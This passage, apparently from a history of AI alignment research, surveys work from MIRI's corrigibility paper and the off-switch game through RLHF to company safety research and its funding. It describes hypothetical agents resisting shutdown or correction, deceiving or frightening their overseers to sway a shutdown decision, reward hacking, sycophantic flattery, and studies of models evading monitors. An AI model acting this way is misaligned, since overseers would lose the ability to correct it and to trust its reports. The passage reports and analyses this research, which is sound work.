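That is slow progress on a question MIRI had been asking for over a decade, though very few people were working on it. The mathematics also moved closer to what MIRI's critics had wanted, because the 2025 agents don't rely on formal proof. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted that future AI systems would rely on it.

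### A machine that accepts correction

MIRI's agenda also covered cases in which designers make a mistake in an agent's goals and want to fix it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why an agent might resist the fix. Suppose the agent ranks possible futures by a utility function U, which gives each future a score. Its programmers meant to give it a different function, U\*, and now want to replace U with U\*. The agent scores this plan by U, and a future in which it no longer pursues U usually scores badly. The agent may fully understand that its programmers meant U\*, but U gives no weight to what they meant.

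The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" calls an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction despite default incentives to resist. The agent should let people change it or turn it off, and preferably help them. It should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety devices or at least tell someone about them, and any machines it builds should be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still have a reason to mislead people and would search for ways to do so that the definition of deception had missed. They compare this to adding a refrigerator to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil, instead of fixing the coil.

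"Corrigibility" studies the simplest form of correction, an off button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent uses a rough utility function for normal work unless the programmers press the button, in which case it uses another that rewards shutting down.

The difficulty is deciding how large to make the reward for shutting down. In an invented example, normal work is worth 10, and the programmers are 50 percent likely to press the shutdown button if the agent leaves them alone. The agent could falsely reassure them, which cuts the chance to 10 percent, or deliberately alarm them, which raises it to 90 percent. Either trick takes effort, which reduces the value of its normal work to 9.

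| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Reassure them falsely | Alarm them on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Adjusted for indifference | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

An agent rewarded for being shut down does best by lying to stay on if the reward is small, and by frightening people into turning it off if the reward is large.

The last row uses "utility indifference", a method based on work by Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors. If the programmers press the button, the agent gets the usual shutdown reward, minus the shutdown reward it expected, plus the reward it would have expected if they hadn't pressed it. On average, the agent then gets the same reward whether or not they press the button, so it won't give up any reward to change their minds.

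This solves the problem in the table and creates two others. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. With a little extra work, it could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it won't. The agent expects the shutdown to go badly if the machines keep running, so the adjustment fully compensates it for that outcome.

In the other problem, an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses its own off button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so normal work appears to be worth 10, and the adjustment credits the agent with 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A more capable agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself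 to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery, because the compensation that causes the trouble also makes the method work. They also did not know how to define a safe shutdown. An agent in charge of a half-finished building, for example, might endanger people nearby if it stopped every machine at once. They ended by calling the subject "wide open", though they also thought that failure to make agents corrigible was reason enough to abandon a project.

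Philosophers later took up the problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it ever escapes people's control, it will turn itself off instead of doing harm, like the tripwires Tallinn hoped for in 2011. Such an AI resembles the agent in the table's second row, which has a reason to frighten people into pressing the button. The proposal's defenders acknowledge this danger but consider it less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

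### Only the human knows the goal

Russell's group at Berkeley wanted a machine that has no fixed goal of its own and accounts for its uncertainty about what people want.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the value alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older method for working out what reward someone is after by watching what they do. It is a flawed way to build assistants because the robot would adopt that reward as its own. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

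In the game, both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ, and θ, which represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching the robot. The designers don't need to program learning or teaching as a separate aim.

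Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is just doing the task. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that in the cooperative game, the human has an incentive to behave informatively. Someone showing a robot how to lay a table might put down one fork very slowly to teach the robot, even though this is a worse way to lay the table.

The robot then has to guess whether it is watching a lesson. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game where the two players share a reward, mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson is worse than mistaking a lesson for ordinary behaviour.

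At first, nobody could solve the game for large problems. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley became the first to solve it in something as complicated as the building game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, they trained an assistant that helps a person build a house without being told what it should look like. People who worked with it needed fewer actions to finish. This is an advance on the small examples of 2016, but a Minecraft house is still much easier to specify than a person's wishes.

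### The off-switch game

The group's best-known result applies the same idea to MIRI's button. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wanted a robot with a positive reason to keep its off switch working, whereas MIRI had achieved only indifference.

The robot is considering an action. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action is. It can go ahead, which includes disabling the switch, turn itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

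Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows what she wants and never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot gains 3 by leaving the switch alone, which is the expected loss from bad actions that she would have stopped.

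Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. A lightning strike on the switch would carry no such information, so the robot would have every reason to guard against it.

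The robot's deference depends on its own doubt and on how well the human decides. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, for good and bad actions alike, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human's chance of error | Going ahead | Waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Waits |
| 70% | 10% | 4.0 | 6.0 | Waits |
| 70% | 40% | 4.0 | 3.0 | Goes ahead |
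| 99% | 0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | Waits |
| 99% | 10% | 9.8 | 8.9 | Goes ahead |
| 100% | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Doesn't matter |

In this example, the robot waits if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human, and it goes ahead if there is any chance the human will make a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake and the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting is then

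Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action when it gets slightly better, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to wait for her when it is less sure of the action's value, or when her decision depends more on how good or bad the action is. It has less reason to wait when it expects the action to be very good or very bad.

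Sometimes a robot should continue even if a person tries to stop it. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. That is sensible, but a machine far more capable than its owners might treat them all like toddlers and not let them switch it off.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is uncertain about everything can't work out which action to propose. In simulations, more uncertainty made the robot more likely to wait but less useful, and usefulness fell further when the robot had more actions to choose from.

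### Objections to the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged an important limitation of their model. The robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision about the switch. If it could get that information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself whether the action was a good idea.

MIRI had published a deeper objection before the game existed. Soares and colleagues argued that an agent's doubt about its goal doesn't help if the programmers made a mistake in how the agent should resolve it. Suppose the programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to be able to complain if it does something alarming. The agent is unsure what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It then resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging the population,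 because it has better evidence about what satisfies them than their complaints.

In the off-switch game, this mistake would be in the robot's starting probabilities. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes that assumption easy to see by using a standard device from game theory, in which Nature first draws the action's value from a distribution that both players know. If the designers gave the robot a distribution that excludes the truth, it can become certain of something false, and the table shows how a robot behaves when it is certain. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) worked through examples in which a programming error of this kind removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. He preferred a system that would still shut down if one small, carefully checked component worked, even if the rest was wrong.

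I think... 

### People who make mistakes

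## How did safety research inside companies differ?

MIRI and the Berkeley group worked mostly with proofs and small invented examples. In June 2016 six machine-learning researchers, three of them at Google, published a list of safety problems they thought people could start studying with ordinary experiments.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Amodei and Olah's co-authors were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Four of the six authors (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano) were the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy that year. Donors paid for some of the work through an FLI grant to Christiano.

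The paper's main example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | How the robot might go wrong | A suggested experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster | Have an agent move a block past vases in random places, without telling it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes | Let an agent distort its own perceptions, and see whether it still pursues the real goal |
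| Scalable oversight | It should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but can't ask about every item | Train an agent on an Atari game while showing it the score only a few times |
| Safe exploration | It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build simulations with many kinds of hazard that a clever agent could foresee |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | Train a speech recogniser on clear speech, and see whether it knows when noise makes it unreliable |

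Amodei and colleagues grouped the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by where the design fails. Side effects and reward hacking occur when the designer has written down the wrong objective. Oversight is difficult when the designer can recognise good work but checking it often is impractical. In exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but the way the system learns causes problems.

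Concrete problems could still be hard to solve. Designers can't list every object a robot might break in advance, so they might penalise it for any change to its surroundings. But then it would also resist changes made by other people. They could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The comparison also depends on how the robot represents the room, because a spinning fan might count as constant or as constantly changing.

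Another idea was to penalise "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent's actions control its future surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes scores only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent gets the maximum score, even though it has changed almost nothing. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase now so that it can't smash it later.

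MIRI's researchers could easily have come up with these puzzles, and the two groups' ideas overlapped a good deal. Amodei and colleagues cited the same evolved circuit that had turned into a radio. They proposed tripwires, as Tallinn had, and warned that a capable agent might see through them. They also suggested making agents indifferent to certain variables, an idea close to Armstrong's work on off buttons.

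"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" disagreed with MIRI about how to present the subject. It said researchers "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" about superintelligence, and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. It listed MIRI and FHI under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical. It mentioned only in brackets the question of whether an agent would let people shut it down, though MIRI and Berkeley researchers had each written a paper on it.

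This probably made it easier for machine-learning researchers to take part. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits the paper with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. As a result, MIRI's central worry, a machine that behaves well until it is too capable for anyone to correct, received less attention.

Researchers later built some of the tests. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulations, including one where an agent has to reach a destination without doing anything irreversible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) instead matches three of the problems to AI systems in real use and looks for aspects of each case that the original definitions didn't cover.

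### Learning a goal from video clips

Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to judge in full. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind made progress on overseeing it by having people judge less than 1 percent of the practice and training a neural network to predict their judgements of the rest (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*).

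The method has four steps, which run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a simulated world, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score the agent's behaviour so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
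4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the model's estimate of the chance that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Suppose the model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1. The predicted chance that a person chooses A is then about 73 percent. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the network to raise the predicted chance of that choice, which narrows the gap between the totals or reverses it.

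Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. This assumption lowers the 73 percent to 71. It is much cruder than the models of human weaknesses that Owain Evans was working on at Oxford.

The team tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real score from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score with ordinary reinforcement learning. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. On the racing game Enduro, the agent beat a similar one that could see the score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short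 clips of that game are confusing.

The evidence for human feedback is limited, despite the number of tasks. Each robotics result with real people came from a single training run, and for two of those tasks one of the researchers gave the feedback. The team ran more repetitions with a program that chose whichever clip had the higher true score, but these tested only the learning method, not how well it works with feedback from people.

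In the best-known demonstration, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody knew how to reward with a formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reported a new way to produce the CoastRunners problem, in which an agent pursues a flawed measure of success. When people made all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what mattered. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. People had to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changed.

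Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could be seen as a special case of Berkeley's cooperative game in which the human can communicate only by stating preferences. But it drew more on earlier experiments on learning from human ratings and rankings. Their main contribution was to make that approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks.

### From backflips to chatbots

The same procedure works on text. A language model writes two answers, a person picks the better one, a reward model learns from many such choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT.

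*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) explains why training models with human feedback, which began as a safety technique, also improved products. A model that has learned only to predict the next word may misunderstand a request. Human feedback teaches it to respond to what the user wants and makes offensive answers less likely.

However, the method relies on people being able to tell which answer is better. People can judge a backflip but may miss a subtle mistake in a long program. Company researchers have therefore looked for ways to extend human judgement. In Constitutional AI, a model evaluates answers against written principles. In debate, two models criticise each other's arguments and a person decides who wins. Iterated distillation and amplification repeatedly trains a new model to imitate a person working with many copies of an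 older, trusted one. Delaney and colleagues considered debate and amplification too early in development to help with products.

Human feedback can also reward the wrong thing, because a model can win approval with flattery as well as good answers. For example, chatbots often claim to share a user's opinions. The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists this kind of failure as reward hacking.

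### Two ways of working

| | MIRI and early value-learning theory | Early company research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What would make an ideal agent safe? | How can people get a learning system to do what they want? |
| Kind of AI | Future machines of unknown design | Neural networks that people could already train |
| Method | Definitions, proofs, small examples | Training runs and measurements |
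| Computing power | Almost none | Little at first, and a great deal for large language models |
| Publication | Preprints, forums and some conferences; MIRI kept most new results private from 2018 | Conferences and preprints at first; more unpublished work later |
| Test of success | The theorem is true and describes the real problem | The system behaves better by some measure |

Computing power was still fairly affordable in 2017. Training an agent on one Atari game took about a day and cost around $25 on a rented machine with a single graphics processor. The human comparisons would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. CHAI or any professor with an FLI grant could have paid for that, though perhaps not for the salaries of engineers who could make deep reinforcement learning work. By 2024, the computation needed to train the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars,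 and few universities could afford to train one from scratch.

Experiments and theorems had opposite weaknesses as tests of success. An experiment can show clearly that a method has failed, but only on systems that people can already build and check. A theorem may apply to machines of any ability, or it may describe a kind of machine that nobody ever builds.

Many researchers didn't fit either category. Universities did a lot of experimental work on robustness, such as Dietterich's project on "unknown unknowns". Robustness means that a system behaves acceptably in situations it didn't meet in training. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that traditional software safety methods don't solve this problem because they assume that people wrote the program's rules explicitly. It also compares the 2016 list with a later one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers robustness,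 monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider setting in which people use AI. Steinhardt and John Schulman helped write both lists.

MIRI also tried to work on machine learning. The agenda it published a month after *Concrete Problems* included how to limit an agent's impact on its surroundings. MIRI soon scaled this work back because departures had left it short of staff, which partly explains its return to more abstract research.

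Some company researchers wrote papers with researchers outside. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* in 2016. In their example, a robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, but people bring it back in whenever it rains. The robot may learn from these interruptions that going outside brings little reward, and start to stay indoors even in good weather. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning avoids this bias in the long run, because it values an action by the best that could follow, even if a person then steps in. Sarsa, another common algorithm, learns from what the robot does next and needs a small change to avoid the bias. Like MIRI's papers, *Safely Interruptible Agents* offered proofs, but they were about algorithms that programmers already used.

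DeepMind later did more theory. *Discovering Agents* (2022) tries to define precisely what makes something an agent, a question that MIRI might have asked. Ramana Kumar, Fallenstein's co-author on the self-reference paper, co-wrote it.

Where researchers worked therefore only roughly indicated what kind of research they did. Their expectations about AI probably mattered more. Researchers who thought deep learning would lead to advanced AI had good reason to experiment on it wherever they worked, while those who expected or hoped for a different approach had less reason to.

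### What three companies published

The 2024 study by Delaney and colleagues is the most detailed count of safety research at the leading companies. They looked for papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024 that could help people develop AI without large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 on the companies' websites and a preprint server, and assigned each to the category that fitted it best. They also considered how each kind of research might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

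| Area | Papers | A main incentive or obstacle for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Makes products more useful, often quickly |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help explain decisions to regulators |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows companies to sell AI for riskier uses, such as surgery |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Governments increasingly require them |
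| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Limits on agents could make them less valuable |
| Honest AI | 3 | Customers want accurate answers, but some methods are still very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | Slow, speculative, and may mean abandoning deep learning |
| Unlearning | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Could provide evidence for regulation or lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Nobody may know which company to blame for a failure |
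| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Suggests that a company's own models may be working against it |

Four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Among the smaller areas, unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to design a biological weapon. Model organisms are fairly simple models that researchers train to deceive people or otherwise misbehave, so they can test remedies on them. Control is a set of precautions that should prevent harm even if a model is misaligned, such as having a weaker but trusted model check the code that a stronger one writes. Safety by design includes MIRI's agent foundations.

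Commercial and public interests can conflict in research on model organisms. If a company demonstrates that its methods fail to remove deception from a model, everyone learns something important. But the result is also evidence that the company knew of the danger, and a court might later find it negligent.

A company that develops safety evaluations has reason to make them easy enough for its own models to pass. Hiring outside testers only partly solves this, because companies may prefer to hire lenient ones. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists should support work on evaluations even though companies were already doing plenty of it.

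Delaney and colleagues' incentive-based explanation fits human feedback very well, but fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic's researchers pioneered the work on model organisms, apparently against the company's commercial interest, and wrote at least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that this might reflect the company's values and history. They left the beliefs of staff and executives out of their analysis because they expected profit to matter more over time. But their sample included only three companies, so one company's priorities can be mistaken for an industry-wide incentive.

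The counts also miss a good deal of research. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interactions between agents, and had published a set of tests for cooperation called Melting Pot, but this work didn't meet the study's criteria, so multi-agent research was less neglected than its count of zero suggests. Companies may also keep robustness research private because it could help attackers.

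A LessWrong commenter on *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* thought the companies' total number of papers was tiny, and wouldn't have been surprised to find more than 90 papers from elsewhere on unlearning alone. That was a guess, but the study didn't count outside research, so it can't show what share of the field's work companies did. Another comment was that counting papers is a poor way to measure research.

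The study is more useful as a guide to what donors might still need to fund. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to do more work on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Other funders had already begun to support safety by design. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government agency, committed £59 million to AI with mathematical safety guarantees, several times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in four grants.

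### What changed after 2024

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up control if outsiders showed it was promising. This seems to have happened at Google DeepMind. Its 2025 papers listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* include one on how hard it is for language models to evade monitors when a task forces them to reason in writing, and one that tests whether advanced models are capable of stealth. There is less sign that companies have filled the other gaps. Papers on control and model organisms were still rare at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026, although many safety researchers publish elsewhere.

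Priorities also changed within a popular area, so many papers in one year don't guarantee that a company will continue the work. In 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can name, and gave the technique lower priority.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared companies with universities directly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, 383 from five companies and 795 from six American universities. Their definition was broader than that of Delaney and colleagues because it included harm from products already in use, and they used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers. The universities included Berkeley, but the study left out nonprofits such as MIRI and Redwood.

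The universities published more safety research, but other researchers cited the companies' work more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Citations measure attention better than quality, and researchers have an obvious reason to read about the models they use.

Strauss and colleagues reported that companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and that only universities still paid attention to ethics and bias. They blamed commercial incentives for much of this. But only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with risks such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. If profit were the main reason companies neglected these risks, universities should have studied them much more.

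Strauss and colleagues also give an explanation that applies to universities. To study how a chatbot affects its users, a researcher needs records of their conversations, reports of what went wrong and details of how the company trained the model. The companies have all of this and share very little of it. An outsider in 2017 could have repeated the Atari experiments with a day's computing and a few hours of someone's time, but no grant can buy data that a company won't release.

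## How did companies come to dominate the field?

Farquhar estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had about five safety researchers at the end of 2016, fewer than MIRI. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Her definition of safety work was loose and probably broader than Farquhar's, but the difference can't explain most of the increase.

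Those 373 people were 3.4 percent of the four companies' staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, likened the investment in safety to "a rounding error" next to the money spent on making the systems more powerful. So the companies came to dominate alignment research even though it remained a small part of their work.

### Researchers changed employers

Four technical advisers judged MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Amodei, Olah and Christiano went on to work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Steinhardt, made his career mainly in a university. Other people who had worked with donor-funded groups also moved to companies.

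| Researcher | Outside companies | At companies |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Adviser to Open Philanthropy | Google and OpenAI; co-founded Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Adviser to Open Philanthropy | Google and OpenAI; co-founded Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser to Open Philanthropy; FLI grant | OpenAI, until he founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 |
| Jan Leike | FHI | DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
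| Ramana Kumar | Co-author of a MIRI paper | DeepMind |
| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student at CHAI | DeepMind |
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy | OpenAI's board; later Anthropic |

Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela was its vice-president of safety and policy. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, names six other OpenAI employees who left to start Anthropic with them.

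Researchers had reasons besides money to join a company, such as the chance to influence how AI turned out. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

Donors also made it easier for companies to hire. Open Philanthropy helped pay for doctoral students at CHAI, and companies could then recruit them without having paid for their training. The foundation didn't regard this as a failure, and it hoped its grant to OpenAI would improve careers for people who wanted to do safety research. But nonprofits had a good chance of losing the people they trained well to companies.

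Some people moved out of companies instead. Christiano left OpenAI for a nonprofit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in *The Alignment Project* that its more than 100 technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Models that outsiders couldn't build

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI remembers when celebrated AI papers used models trained on a laptop at a conference. OpenAI spent $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020, and more than $100 million on a model a few years later, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. CHAI's first grant from Open Philanthropy averaged $1.1 million a year, so training GPT-3 once would have used more than four years of that funding.

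Alignment researchers needed large models because some of the failures that worried them can happen only in capable systems. For example, a model has to be able to write a long program to hide a subtle flaw in one, and it has to be able to recognise a test to behave well only while someone is testing it.

OpenAI broke with its earlier practice by not publishing GPT-3's source code. Biderman objected that the people who develop a model shouldn't "control who can do what studies" of it. She and other members of an online chat group built an open alternative, and in early 2023 the group became the nonprofit EleutherAI. With a budget of under $3 million a year, it no longer tries to build the largest open models. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have spent only about $6 million training its chatbot, but even that was twice EleutherAI's annual budget.

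Outsiders can pay to send questions to a company's model and study its answers. To examine the network itself or retrain it freely, they need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. Other companies publish weights for somewhat less capable models, and these are enough for a good deal of interpretability and control research. But outsiders can't study a model that a company hasn't released unless the company agrees.

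Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A nonprofit with enough money could rent some of the rest, but it would also need engineers who could train a large model, and companies paid them much more than nonprofits did.

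EleutherAI staff have tripled or quadrupled their pay by leaving for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI advertised one safety job at $555,000 and filled it in early 2026 with someone from Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026), an online summary of a Bloomberg report. EleutherAI's budget would cover about five such salaries. The job isn't typical, but it shows that a nonprofit hiring a leading safety researcher may have to compete with two companies that are already bidding against each other.

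### Donors who backed companies

Some of the field's donors helped start these companies. Thiel, an early donor to MIRI, met a founder of DeepMind at a MIRI event and became the company's first investor. Tallinn was another important early investor. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Thiel and Tallinn lost whatever influence their shares had given them.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2024 Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, took a stake in Anthropic and said its goal was to maintain ethical commitments.

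A company's founders may listen to an investor when they wouldn't listen to an outside critic. But an investor also gains when the company does well, and Tallinn and Moskovitz continued to fund many of the outside researchers who study Anthropic's models. A researcher might hesitate to criticise a company that their funder partly owns, even if the funder wouldn't mind.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI a $30 million grant and received no shares in return. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years, with a board seat for Karnofsky. He would oversee safety and governance work jointly with another director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

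Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it made the grant much more for the partnership with OpenAI than for what OpenAI would do with the money. The foundation saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best combined an explicit aim of building transformative AI with leading research and top staff. It thought such organisations would largely determine whether people could do safety research effectively, especially if companies became more important than universities. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought a close relationship with a leading laboratory would prepare it for more possible futures than funding any one line of research.

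The two organisations had not always agreed. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely, which the foundation thought might be dangerous if some discoveries needed to stay secret. By 2017 the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected some later.

The foundation disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. The foundation had relied heavily on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI as one of the two leading organisations. They were right about OpenAI's importance, but a foundation making its largest grant in the area could have used advice from people with less at stake.

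### Did the grant buy influence or speed up the race?

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI wanted public approval from Open Philanthropy, a foundation many effective altruists trusted, rather than its money. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was only 3 percent of the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, and he worried that future donors would take it as an endorsement.

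A commenter replied that pledged money isn't the same as money received. That was a good point, because OpenAI received only about $137 million in donations in its first four years. If the foundation paid the whole grant in that time, it supplied more than a fifth of the total. This weakens Hoffman's argument that the sum was too small to matter, but strengthens his other objection, that if the money did matter, it would expand an organisation that was increasing the risk from AI.

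Defenders of the grant think that without it, OpenAI would have found other money, or turned to investors and set up its profit-making company sooner. One critic answered with a comparison to drawing balls from an urn. If each large experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that impresses major investors, OpenAI would have a 66 percent chance of at least one success with $107 million and a 75 percent chance with $137 million. This calculation simplifies how research works and leaves out OpenAI's other expenses, but the grant could have made a difference without being essential. The difference would be much smaller if other donors would have replaced the money.

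Evidence that the board seat made OpenAI safer is harder to find. In 2018, while Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI published a charter promising to avoid a competitive race that left no time for adequate safety precautions, but nobody has shown that he was responsible for the promise. In 2019, OpenAI created a company whose investors could earn a limited profit, and by 2021 some of its leading safety researchers had moved to Anthropic. Supporters of the grant have said that the seat led to improvements that confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

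OpenAI received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, which had said it would ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The public evidence shows few such differences, so it is unclear what the foundation got in return. There is only indirect evidence that the grant sped up AI development.

### What the newer nonprofits do

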